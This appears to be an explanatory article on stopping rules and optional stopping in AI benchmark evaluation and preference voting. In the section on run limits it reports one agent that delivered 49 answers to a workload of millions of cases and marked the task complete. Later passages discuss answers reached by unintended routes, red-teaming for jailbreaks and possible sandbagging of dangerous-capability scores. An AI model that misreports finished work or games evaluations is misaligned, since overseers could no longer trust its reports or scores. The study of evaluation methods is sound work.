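# Stopping rules in AI evaluation and human preference data collection

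## Samples, tests and stopping rules

A stopping rule determines, after each observation or batch, whether to collect more data. Every evaluation of an AI model has one, even if nobody has written it down. For example, someone decides how many test questions to give the model, or when enough people have voted in a comparison of two chatbots. Often the choice doesn't matter. But when the results so far influence the decision to stop, the usual statistics can mislead, because the standard formulas assume that the decision didn't depend on the results.

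Abraham Wald and his colleagues at Columbia University worked on stopping rules during the Second World War for industrial quality control, where checking results as they arrive can answer a question with fewer observations. Medical researchers later adopted the methods for clinical trials. The same statistics apply to a benchmark run or a collection of human votes, since both produce estimates from a sample.

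### Why a score is an estimate

A benchmark is a set of test items with a method for scoring the answers. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) assumes that the items are a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of possible questions, and takes the average score over that population as the quantity to estimate. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right might have scored differently on another draw of 100. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, also treats an evaluation as an experiment and its score as a noisy estimate.

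*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). The confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for luck in the choice of questions, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator who cares only about the benchmark's own questions can ignore that luck, but most claims about what a model can do extend beyond those questions.

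Scores vary by chance even on a fixed set of items, because a model may answer the same item differently on a second trial (one run of a model on one item). Language models generate text by drawing each token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve coding agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Within a single configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature zero removes the randomness in theory but did not remove it in practice, and one agent's scores at that setting ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Rounding differences in the hardware and the way servers batch requests can change an early token, which can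 lead the agent to take different steps afterward. The gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation, between 0.7 and 1.8 points, is a better guide to how far one run might fall from the average. Variation of that size could still account for many of the two- or three-point improvements that papers report.

Scores on other tests are steadier. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centric language models, reports three runs per benchmark with only the random seed changed, and almost 90% of the results vary by less than one point. The noisiest benchmarks tend to be small, and one with 100 questions had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points.

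Miller puts the two sources of chance into one formula. The variance of a score, which is the square of its typical error, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of items, $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ measures how much the model's average performance differs from item to item, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ measures how much its answers to the same item vary. Running each item $K$ times divides the second term by $K$ and leaves the first alone. In Miller's worked case, with right-or-wrong scoring and difficulty spread evenly from impossible to certain, a second trial per item removes a third of the variance, and no number of trials removes more than two thirds. "Collect more data" is therefore ambiguous in AI evaluation. A collector who keeps adding trials but no new items soon gains very little.

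Human judgments add another source of chance, because a single vote depends on who happens to cast it. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the data points. They had more than two labels to choose from, so full agreement was harder to reach than in a choice between two responses.

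### Testing whether A beats B

Suppose that judges see a prompt with two responses, one from model A and one from model B, and vote for the better one, with no ties allowed. After 500 votes, A has 275, or 55%. This is an estimate of the win rate, the probability that a judge prefers A's response. Could the true win rate be 50%?

That possibility is the null hypothesis, the assumption under test, which usually stands for "no difference". The p-value measures how well the votes fit it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the chance of getting a test statistic at least as large as the one observed if all the assumptions behind the calculation hold, including the null hypothesis. A test statistic is a number that measures how far the data lie from what the assumptions predict, and here it is the distance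 from an even split. If the win rate is 50% and the votes are independent, one of the two models will get 275 or more votes out of 500 about 2.8% of the time, so the p-value is 0.028.

The calculation behind the 2.8% assumes that the models are equal, so the result cannot be the probability that they are. More importantly for stopping rules, Greenland and colleagues argue that the p-value tests all the assumptions at once, including those about how the researchers conducted the study. A small value may therefore mean that A is better or that someone broke the protocol.

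To turn a p-value into a decision, the evaluator picks a threshold beforehand, usually 0.05, and declares a difference when the p-value falls to it or below. The Type I error rate is the probability of declaring a difference when none exists. With 500 votes the rule amounts to declaring a winner when either model reaches 273, and between two equal models that happens 4.4% of the time. (Votes come in whole numbers, so the rate cannot land on 5% exactly.)

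Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when one exists. If A's true win rate is 55%, a test on 500 votes detects the difference about 59% of the time, and one on 1,000 votes about 88%. If the true rate is 52%, 500 votes give a power of only about 13%. Close races between models are common, and many published gaps are not statistically significant. In a public comparison of several models that *evalci* re-analysed, this was true of a third of the gaps between leaderboard neighbours after correction for the number of comparisons.

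The standard error describes the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from sampling alone. For scores of 0 or 1, such as votes for B or A, Miller gives it as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the observed share. With 275 votes out of 500 it comes to 2.2 percentage points. Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many votes. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 50.6% to 59.4%. The 95% belongs to the procedure: over many valid applications, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. Any one interval either contains it or does not.

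All these numbers depend on the 500 votes being independent. The votes aren't independent if ten judges vote on each of 50 prompts, because a prompt that happens to be bad for B can lose B several votes at once. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large when it allowed for such clusters.

### Stopping rules and stopping times

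The stopping time, written $N$, is the point at which a stopping rule ends collection, counted here in votes. $N$ is constant if the rule is to stop at 500 votes, but random if the rule is to stop when A leads by 20, because it then depends on which votes come in.

A stopping time $N$ may depend only on what the collector has observed so far. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) gives the exact condition that the first $n$ observations must always determine whether $N \leq n$. "Stop when A leads by 20" meets this condition because the collector can check the lead after each vote. "Stop when A's lead is as large as it will ever get" does not, because nobody can recognise that moment without seeing the later votes. A collector who has all 1,000 votes and publishes only the first 640, where the lead peaked, is selecting from a finished record, which violates even this loose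 condition.

The important distinction among genuine stopping times is whether the results influence the stop. Outcome-blind stopping does not depend on the results seen so far, and the standard case is a sample size fixed in advance. In outcome-triggered stopping, the collector stops or continues because of those results. The collector may follow a declared rule, with the trigger written down before the votes come in. Optional stopping is outcome-triggered stopping at the collector's discretion, with no correction in the analysis.

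Usage of "optional stopping" varies. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) informally applies the term to any "peeking at the results to decide whether to collect more data", which would include declared rules. The narrower sense, which excludes them, is more useful for judging an evaluation, because a statistician can account for a declared rule in calculations. Declaring a rule is not enough by itself, however. If a collector announces "we stop when p falls below 0.05" and then reports the ordinary p-value, that value is still wrong, even though the rule was disclosed.

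A list of votes doesn't show whether the stopping was outcome-blind or outcome-triggered. Suppose that the money runs out after 500 votes. The stopping was outcome-blind if the budget was fixed and the collector would have spent all of it however the votes fell. But if the head of the project would have found money for another 200 votes had A been behind, then A's lead helped to cause the stop, and the stopping was outcome-triggered even if nobody thought of it that way. The two cases differ in what would have happened if the votes had gone otherwise.

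Collection can also end when the confidence interval is narrow enough, say four percentage points on each side. This is strictly outcome-triggered, because the width depends on the votes through $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$, but it follows a declared rule if the target is written down beforehand. The observed win rate has little effect on the stopping point unless the contest is lopsided. The target takes 601 votes at a win rate of 50%, 595 at 55% and 217 at 90%. Which model is winning doesn't matter, because 30% and 70% give the same width. If the collector instead decides during collection that the interval is "narrow enough", and does so when it happens to exclude 50%, this is optional stopping.

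When the collector stops because model A has moved ahead, the outcome has clearly triggered the stop, and the trigger favours A. The evaluators might declare in advance that they will check after every 100 votes and stop if A leads by a stated margin. More commonly, the decision is discretionary. After 500 votes A has 270, the p-value is 0.08, and someone suggests collecting another hundred. Nobody would have suggested it if A had 275. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) class both the choice of sample size in response to the data and the frequency of looks as problems of monitoring. Unplanned monitoring of this kind breaks the 5% guarantee, since each further look is another opportunity for a winner to emerge by chance.

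### A p-value belongs to one sampling plan

The p-value depends on the stopping rule. It is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so it includes the probabilities of results that did not occur. The sampling plan, which includes the stopping rule, determines which results were possible.

A small case makes this concrete. Ten votes come in, eight for A and two for B, and the tenth vote is one of B's. Count only results in A's favour as extreme. If the plan was to collect ten votes whatever happened, the p-value is the probability that A gets eight, nine or ten of them when the win rate is 50%. That is 56/1024, or 5.5%. But perhaps the plan was to stop at B's second vote. A result at least as good for A is then one in which B's second vote comes at the tenth vote or later, so B must have won at most one of the first nine. The probability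 of that is 10/512, or 2.0%. The same ten votes in the same order miss the 5% threshold under one plan and pass it under the other, and both calculations are right. (Some statisticians take this as a reason to distrust p-values, since the votes themselves have not changed.)

The second plan is outcome-triggered, but its p-value is valid because the rule specifies what the collector would have done after every possible sequence of votes. Optional stopping has no such rule. The collector stopped at ten votes because the count looked good, or because it was late, and cannot say what they would have done with a different count. The p-value is therefore undefined, because there is no defined set of possible results whose probabilities can be added up. Software will still print 5.5%, which is the p-value for a fixed plan of ten votes. Confidence intervals have the same weakness, since a 95% interval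 typically contains the values that a test at the 5% level would not reject.

Ramdas and Wang (2024) note in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that an analyst who receives a dataset without a record of how it was collected may be unable to calculate a correct p-value. This situation is common if *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* (2020) is right that statisticians typically do not know their sampling plan. Researchers run out of resources, or have an ethical duty to end a clinical trial early, so the sampling plan that the test assumed was never the one they were actually following.

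Readers also need to know whether a result would have been reported if it had gone the other way. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* considers a p-value that stays valid however the experimenter chooses the number of observations. If the experimenter stops only when this p-value reaches 0.05, then under the null hypothesis there is at least a 95% chance of never stopping. Readers can take a reported 0.05 at face value only if they would certainly have heard about the experiment even if it had never reached that threshold.

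## How AI evaluations decide when to stop

An AI evaluation needs several nested decisions about when to stop, whereas a count of votes needs only one. Evaluators decide when each run of the model ends, how often to repeat an item, how much of the benchmark to use, and when to end the whole testing campaign. Unlike a decision about whether to collect more trials, a limit within a run changes what each trial measures.

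### From a single run to a whole campaign

A chatbot finishes a quiz question by answering it, but an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line) could carry on for hours. Evaluators therefore usually cap the tokens, time, steps or money an agent can use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) that caps keep tests affordable and comparable. They also rest on the assumption that a larger budget wouldn't change the result much.

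An agent can end its own run, too. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to produce a cheap, scalable solution to a large workload, and the test software stopped many of them at that limit. One agent, however, mistook a workload of millions of cases for one of 49, delivered 49 answers, and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. When the researchers removed the limit, some agents improved substantially, while others stayed weak for reasons unrelated to the budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) sets a target of 100 million tokens per task and resumes the session of any agent that quits earlier.

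Evaluators must also decide how many trials to run on each item. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compiles the settings that 61 sources reported for five benchmarks. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, requires five trials per task and sets time limits that entrants cannot change. Scale AI's leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, uses one trial. Epoch AI, a research group, used 32 in one test on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.6 reports between 5 and 15 for Terminal-Bench, depending on the setup.

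Evaluators can use every item in a benchmark, a subset fixed in advance, or a sample chosen along the way. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on more efficient testing and cites evidence that less than 20% of the items in some widely used benchmarks can give nearly the same results as the full set. Some adaptive methods use the answers so far to pick the most informative next item. The chosen items no longer represent the benchmark, so a plain average of the answers can mislead, and two models may face different questions. Other methods use the answers so far to decide whether to continue. For example, optstop, an AISI tool presented in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), stops testing when an estimate is precise or stable enough. Telling two closely matched models apart may still require almost the full benchmark.

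An evaluation campaign ends when a launch date arrives, the money runs out, or someone judges that the team has tried enough, not at a point determined by the data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, describes evaluators working under intense time pressure because developers publish their reports on commercial schedules.

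AISI set out a more explicit plan in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). It starts with automated tests, which take a few days. If they produce concerning or surprising findings, AISI spends another week or two on tests that need more manual work. If the concern remains, it spends several weeks on expert testing and sometimes studies with human participants. If the first results are unremarkable, testing ends there. This is outcome-triggered stopping under a declared rule, although AISI still has to judge what counts as "concerning". AISI called the plan a work in progress and raised the concern that the quick tests might miss something the slow ones would catch.

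### What developers publish

Many published scores come without the information needed to tell how testing ended. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 42 (69%) gave no token budget, 47 (77%) gave no time limit, 57 (93%) gave no cost limit, and 34 (56%) did not give the number of trials per task.

These figures need some care because a source that mentions no cost limit may not have had one. The Terminal-Bench paper, for example, states that it set no token cap. Many sources are also launch announcements, which may leave such details to a longer technical document. The missing trial counts are harder to excuse, because every evaluation has a number of trials.

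Published limits can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's testing and safety, originally described one evaluation as having "a 1M token limit". Six days after releasing the report on May 28, Anthropic corrected this to "an unlimited token budget".

Reasons for stopping get less attention than limits. None of the six settings in the tabulation concerns why the evaluators stopped. In their summary checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state the number of runs, what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they preregistered the conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong. The checklist has no separate item for how developers chose the number of runs. A developer could therefore satisfy it without readers being able to tell whether the sample size was planned or the developer kept adding runs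 until the result looked right.

### When a fixed budget hides ability

A token limit set before the first run doesn't depend on the results, but it can still make them misleading. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted five benchmarks with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. The researchers also reused earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests with budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens, bringing the total to twelve models.

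Each model made ten runs per task in the main experiment. In five, it learned whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other five, it got no such feedback. The software summarized older parts of long runs so that a model could work beyond its normal memory limit. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but a run also ended when another model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. This equivalence rule ended far more runs than the token budget did. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, it ended 98% of the runs without feedback. The main exception was Terminal-Bench, where 34% of the runs without feedback used up their tokens.

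The researchers then compared success at the usual published budget with success at their own budget. The last column below shows the rough gain in success per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
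|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench seems almost unaffected if one looks only at the points gained, but its tested budget was less than one and a half times the top of the usual range. HealthBench had 625 times its usual budget and still barely moved. To see whether a score had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast it was still rising at the limit:

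$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y(t)$ is the model's score after $t$ tokens, in percentage points. A curve counted as flat if $g_{\text{cap}}$ was below 1, so one that gained about 0.3 points from the last doubling of the budget still counted as rising. All six models had rising curves on Terminal-Bench, and none did on HealthBench.

The two large gains are less certain than they look. FrontierMath contributed only twelve problems, and the paper reports an average gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, but part of it came from extra guesses, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. Scoring only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback lowered success rates on most benchmarks, but the researchers report that it did not change the effects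 of larger budgets.

The evidence from cybersecurity is stronger. AISI and the security company Irregular found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 per run. *More compute, more capability* (AISI, 2026) expresses the effect as a time horizon, which here means how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The most capable models had an estimated time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest ones first.

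Giving models the same limit doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, since newer models tend to gain more from a larger budget. AISI found that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model, notes a similar case in which Opus 5 came close to another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, on two cybersecurity tests with a two-hour budget but fell behind at six hours.

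When a model's score is still rising as its budget increases, AISI describes the score as a lower bound on the model's capability. More trials at the same budget would not help, because they only narrow the confidence interval around performance at that budget. An evaluation can therefore have a Type I error rate of exactly 5% and still lead to a wrong conclusion about what the model can do.

### Stopping at a failure or a comfortable score

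In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave or get around its safeguards. They often stop at the first failure, because one working attack proves that the safeguard can fail and the developer can start to fix it. But one failure gives little information about how often the safeguard fails, and dividing one by the number of attempts gives a biased estimate of that rate.

If testers find no failure, something else has to end the search. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) of critical severity. How reassuring this is depends on how hard people looked. If a safeguard failed 3% of the time, testers would still see no failure in 100 independent attempts about one time in twenty. Real attempts are not independent, since testers learn from what didn't work, so even a large number of them is hard to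 turn into a probability. AISI noted in 2024 that its expert testers usually tried each scenario only once.

Capability elicitation means trying different prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. A developer may be happy to stop once the score looks high when preparing a launch, or once it looks low when testing for dangerous capabilities. Stopping at a low score is more worrying because a failure may only show that the prompt was poor or a tool was missing, whereas a genuine success shows that the model can do the task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for letting people clear incidental obstacles, such as a website's test for bots, when the aim is to find the upper limit of what an agent can do.

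METR (formerly ARC Evals), an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed a stopping rule for elicitation in 2024. Evaluators work on one set of tasks, the development set, and keep a separate test set for the final score. They look at why the model fails on the development set and fix what they can. They may stop when they have dealt with every spurious failure (such as a crashed tool or a refusal unrelated to ability) and all the major types of genuine failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing, they may also stop after dealing with the five most important.

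This rule is outcome-triggered, but it depends on the kind of failure that remains, which makes it harder for evaluators to stop just because they like the score. Someone still has to judge which failures are spurious. METR had not yet tried the full procedure when it published the guidelines, and described them as informed guesses.

### Four practices in one evaluation

Optional stopping is easy to confuse with other ways of letting results influence a score. Suppose a team wants to show that its model, A, beats a rival's published score of 57% on a 100-task benchmark.

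A scores 49% on the first run. The team reads the transcripts, finds that the test software crashed on six tasks, fixes it and reruns those six. Four now succeed, which raises A's score to 53%. The team then tries three new prompts on the same 100 tasks, gets 52%, 55% and 59%, and keeps the third. It runs the whole benchmark again with that prompt, and A scores 56%. Someone suggests another run, which gives 58%, and then another, which gives 64%. The average of these three runs is 59.3%, ahead of the rival, so the team stops. The team would have tried a fourth run if the average had still been behind. It announces A's score as 64%.

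Only the decision to stop after the third of these final runs is optional stopping. If the team had committed in advance to exactly three final runs and got the same scores, there would have been no optional stopping, but the other three practices would remain.

The team selected among finished runs when it reported 64%. It could correct this without more runs by publishing the average, or at least by stating that 64% was the best of three. The size of the effect depends on how much scores vary from run to run. If they vary as much as on the 100-question benchmark in *Jais 3* (a standard deviation of 3.1 points) and follow a normal distribution, the expected best of three runs is 2.6 points above the true average, even if the team planned all three before it started.

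Fixing the number of runs also doesn't correct for the choice of prompt. The third prompt may be better in general, may suit these particular 100 tasks, or may just have had a lucky run. New runs on the same tasks correct for a lucky first run, but not for a prompt that happens to suit those tasks. The usual remedy, which AISI uses to avoid overestimating a model, is to choose prompts on development tasks and measure the score on other tasks.

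The repair is the most defensible of the four, since a crash reflects a fault in the software, not the model. Such faults are common enough to look for. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) reports refusals and tool faults among the problems in a set of 6,390 test transcripts. But in the example, the team only looked because the score was low. If A had started at 60%, they might not have noticed the crashes, and nobody checked whether similar crashes had lowered the rival's score. A rule that requires reruns after specific technical faults, whatever the score, avoids most of this problem. For example, McFadyen and colleagues reran every run in which a single call to the model hit a 90-minute limit.

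Anthropic used two methods to correct Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. After publishing the model's 2026 system card, Anthropic improved its software for spotting answers that the model had reached by an unintended route. The software flagged three more answers in the best-scoring single-agent setup. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the problems, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent setup, the software flagged eleven answers. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems. Eight of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

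Marking an answer wrong is stricter than rerunning the problem, because the model might have solved it properly on a second try. Both corrections were small and lowered Anthropic's score, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have been looking for a better result. But it rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, which makes comparisons with other setups less reliable.

In a test for dangerous capabilities, the concern is that researchers will push scores down rather than up. METR warned researchers not to use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total score, and said it would treat a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming.

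Fixing the number of final runs also doesn't determine when the team stops trying new prompts. If the team would have written a fourth prompt had the third scored 54%, the prompt search had its own undeclared stopping rule. The three planned runs came after that search, so they could not remove the rule's effect.

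## How repeated looks produce false positives

A look is an inspection of the accumulated results at which collection could stop. The team in the last example stopped after its third run because its average had moved ahead of the rival's score. The harm from stopping for that reason is easier to measure with votes. In the earlier case, the evaluator collects another hundred votes because A has only 270 of the first 500. At 600 votes, a test at the 5% level requires 325 for A, so A needs 55 of the new hundred. If the two models are equally good, each vote is a coin toss, and A gets at least 55 of the hundred 18% of the time.

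The second test reuses the 500 old votes, which left A just short of the threshold, and the new votes can push the total over it. If A had reached the threshold at 500 votes, the evaluator would have stopped, and no later votes could have reversed a false positive. Each additional look can therefore only add false positives.

### Counting every sequence

With only a few votes, we can count every possible outcome. Small samples are also realistic. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that people who test AI systems often use only 10 to 50 cases and decide when to stop as they collect them.

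Suppose an evaluator looks at the results after 5, 8, 11 and 13 votes, and declares A better if it has at least 5, 7, 9 or 10 wins respectively. If the models are equal, all 8,192 possible sequences of 13 votes are equally likely. We assume voting continues after a declaration, so that every sequence has the same length. The false positive rate is the share of sequences in which the evaluator declares A better at one of the four looks.

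At the first look, A must have won all five votes. One sequence in 32 does this, which is 256 of the 8,192.

At the second look, A needs seven wins out of eight. An evaluator who is still collecting has seen at most four wins in the first five votes, so A must have exactly four and then win the next three. The one loss can fall on any of the first five votes, so this happens in 5 of the 256 possible sequences of eight votes, or 160 in 8,192.

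At the third look, A needs nine wins out of eleven, so it must have exactly six after eight votes and win the next three. There are 28 ways to win six of eight votes, but three of them begin with five straight wins, which would have ended the test at the first look. The other 25 give a probability of 25 in 2,048, or 100 in 8,192.

A needs ten wins at the last look, so it must have exactly eight after eleven votes and then win the last two. It can reach eight by winning six of the first eight votes and two of the next three, which can happen in 25 × 3 = 75 ways. It can also win five of the first eight and all of the next three. There are 56 ways to win five of eight votes, but one of them ended at the first look, so this adds 55 ways, for a total of 130.

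| Look | Wins A needs | Sequences that pass this test | Declared at an earlier look | New false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 votes | 5 | 256 (3.1%) | 0 | 256 |
| After 8 votes | 7 | 288 (3.5%) | 128 | 160 |
| After 11 votes | 9 | 268 (3.3%) | 168 | 100 |
| After 13 votes | 10 | 378 (4.6%) | 248 | 130 |

The new false positives add up to 646 of 8,192 sequences, or 7.9%, although no single test has an error rate above 4.6%. Adding the four error rates would give 14.5%. The true figure is lower because the looks share data, and many sequences that give a false positive at one look also give one at another.

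The evaluator stops before the thirteenth vote in 516 of these sequences. In 268 of those 516, A would have had fewer than ten wins at the end, so waiting would have corrected more than half of the early mistakes.

### The table of repeated looks

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classical calculations in 1969, in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. They asked, among other things, whether the increased risk of a false positive becomes noticeable only after very many tests. *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, by Sanborn and Hills, describes the best-known case. Normally distributed data with known variance arrive in equal batches, and the experimenter tests after each batch and stops at the first p-value below 0.05.

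| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 12.6% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 50 | 32.0% |
| 100 | 37.4% |

The damage comes early. The second look adds 3.3 percentage points, while the tenth adds less than one. The later looks add less because they mostly re-test old data. If $Z_m$ and $Z_n$ are the z-scores (the distance from the null hypothesis in standard errors) after $m$ and $n$ observations, with $m$ smaller than $n$, then under the null hypothesis

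$$\operatorname{corr}(Z_m, Z_n) = \sqrt{m/n}$$

The first two of ten equal looks have a correlation of 0.71, and the last two have one of 0.95.

In 1974, Klim McPherson summarized this result for doctors in a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit it with making the problem accessible to people without statistical training. The note also gave stricter thresholds that keep the overall error rate at 5%.

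### Adding data after an inconclusive result

Researchers usually take extra looks without planning to. They collect what seems like enough data, find nothing significant and add a little more. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated this practice 15,000 times with two groups that did not differ. The simulated researcher tested after 20 observations per group and, if the result was not significant, added 10 per group and tested once more. This produced a false positive 7.7% of the time.

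Simmons et al. found that many of their colleagues thought the practice had only a trivial effect, so they also simulated more persistent researchers, who kept adding observations until the result was significant or each group had 50.

| Observations added per group between tests | First test at 10 per group | First test at 20 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 11.5% |
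| 20 | 12.7% | 10.4% |

Even the least frequent testing doubled the false positive rate from the nominal 5%. In the first simulation, the rate rose from 7.7% to 14.4% when the researcher could also choose between two outcome measures or use their average. An AI evaluator who tracks both accuracy and a judge's preferences has much the same freedom to choose an outcome.

### Looking without a limit

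If the evaluator never has to stop, rejection of a true null hypothesis is certain. Error Statistics' *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who had been telling colleagues so since 1950. His reason was the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a random sum strays from its expected value. Let $D_n$ be A's lead over B after $n$ votes between equal models, counted as negative when B is ahead. With probability one,

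$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{|D_n|}{\sqrt{2n \ln\ln n}} = 1$$

The z-score is $D_n/\sqrt{n}$, so its absolute value repeatedly returns to about $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, which grows without limit and eventually passes 1.96 or any other fixed threshold. The observed win rate still converges to 50%, but slightly more slowly than the standard error shrinks. *Minimax rates without the fixed sample size assumption* (2020) states this result for the average, whose squared distance from the true mean is of order $n^{-1}\log\log n$ infinitely often.

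A rougher argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the evaluator looks after 100 votes, then 10,000, then a million, multiplying the total by 100 each time. New votes make up 99% of the data at each later look, so the tests are almost independent and each has about a 5% chance of a false positive. As the number of looks grows, the chance of avoiding a false positive at every one shrinks toward zero, but each look requires 100 times as many total votes as the last.

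The chance of a false positive approaches certainty slowly because $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ grows slowly. Its value is 1.97 at a thousand votes, 2.29 at a million and 2.46 at a billion, and it reaches 3 only at about $10^{39}$ votes. These figures describe the long-run size of the peaks, but a lucky sequence can cross a threshold much earlier. Still, after 1,000 equally spaced looks, the chance of a false positive at the 5% level is only about 53%.

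The average wait for a rejection is infinite. One of Wald's identities implies that, if the average number of votes were finite, it would equal the average squared lead at the stopping point. But an evaluator who stops at a z-score of 1.96 or more has a squared lead at least 3.84 times the number of votes, so the two averages could not be equal. No real evaluation can wait until rejection is certain, and the practical danger is in the first few looks.

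### What makes the inflation larger or smaller

The false positive rate depends on the spacing of looks as well as their number. If the first look comes after 1,000 votes, a second after 1,010 raises the rate by only about half a percentage point, because the two tests share almost all their data. A second look after 2,000 votes raises it by 3.3 points. Five equally spaced looks give a rate of 14.2%, but if the vote total grows by a huge factor between looks, the rate can get close to 22.6%, the figure for five independent tests.

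Because only the ratios between sample sizes matter, a larger evaluation is no safer if the sample size at every look grows in proportion. Five equally spaced looks carry the same risk of a false positive whether the last comes at 500 votes or 5 million, apart from the effects of counting whole votes. Delaying the first look lowers the risk, as Simmons and colleagues found when they raised the first test from 10 observations per group to 20.

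A maximum sample size keeps the risk of a false positive below certainty, unless the evaluator raises the maximum whenever the result is disappointing. Even a fixed maximum doesn't bring the rate back to 5%. For testing after every vote, *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives a rate of 17.1% with a maximum of 50 votes and 22.7% with a maximum of 100. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a blog post that reproduced the 1969 calculations by simulation, found 26% with a maximum of 150.

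These rates for votes are lower than those in the classical table, at 22.7% versus 37.4% after 100 looks. Votes come in whole numbers, so a two-sided exact test cannot reach the 5% level before the sixth vote, and afterward its actual error rate at any single look is often well below 5%. The difference is largest when an evaluator tests very small samples, and it shrinks as the batches grow.

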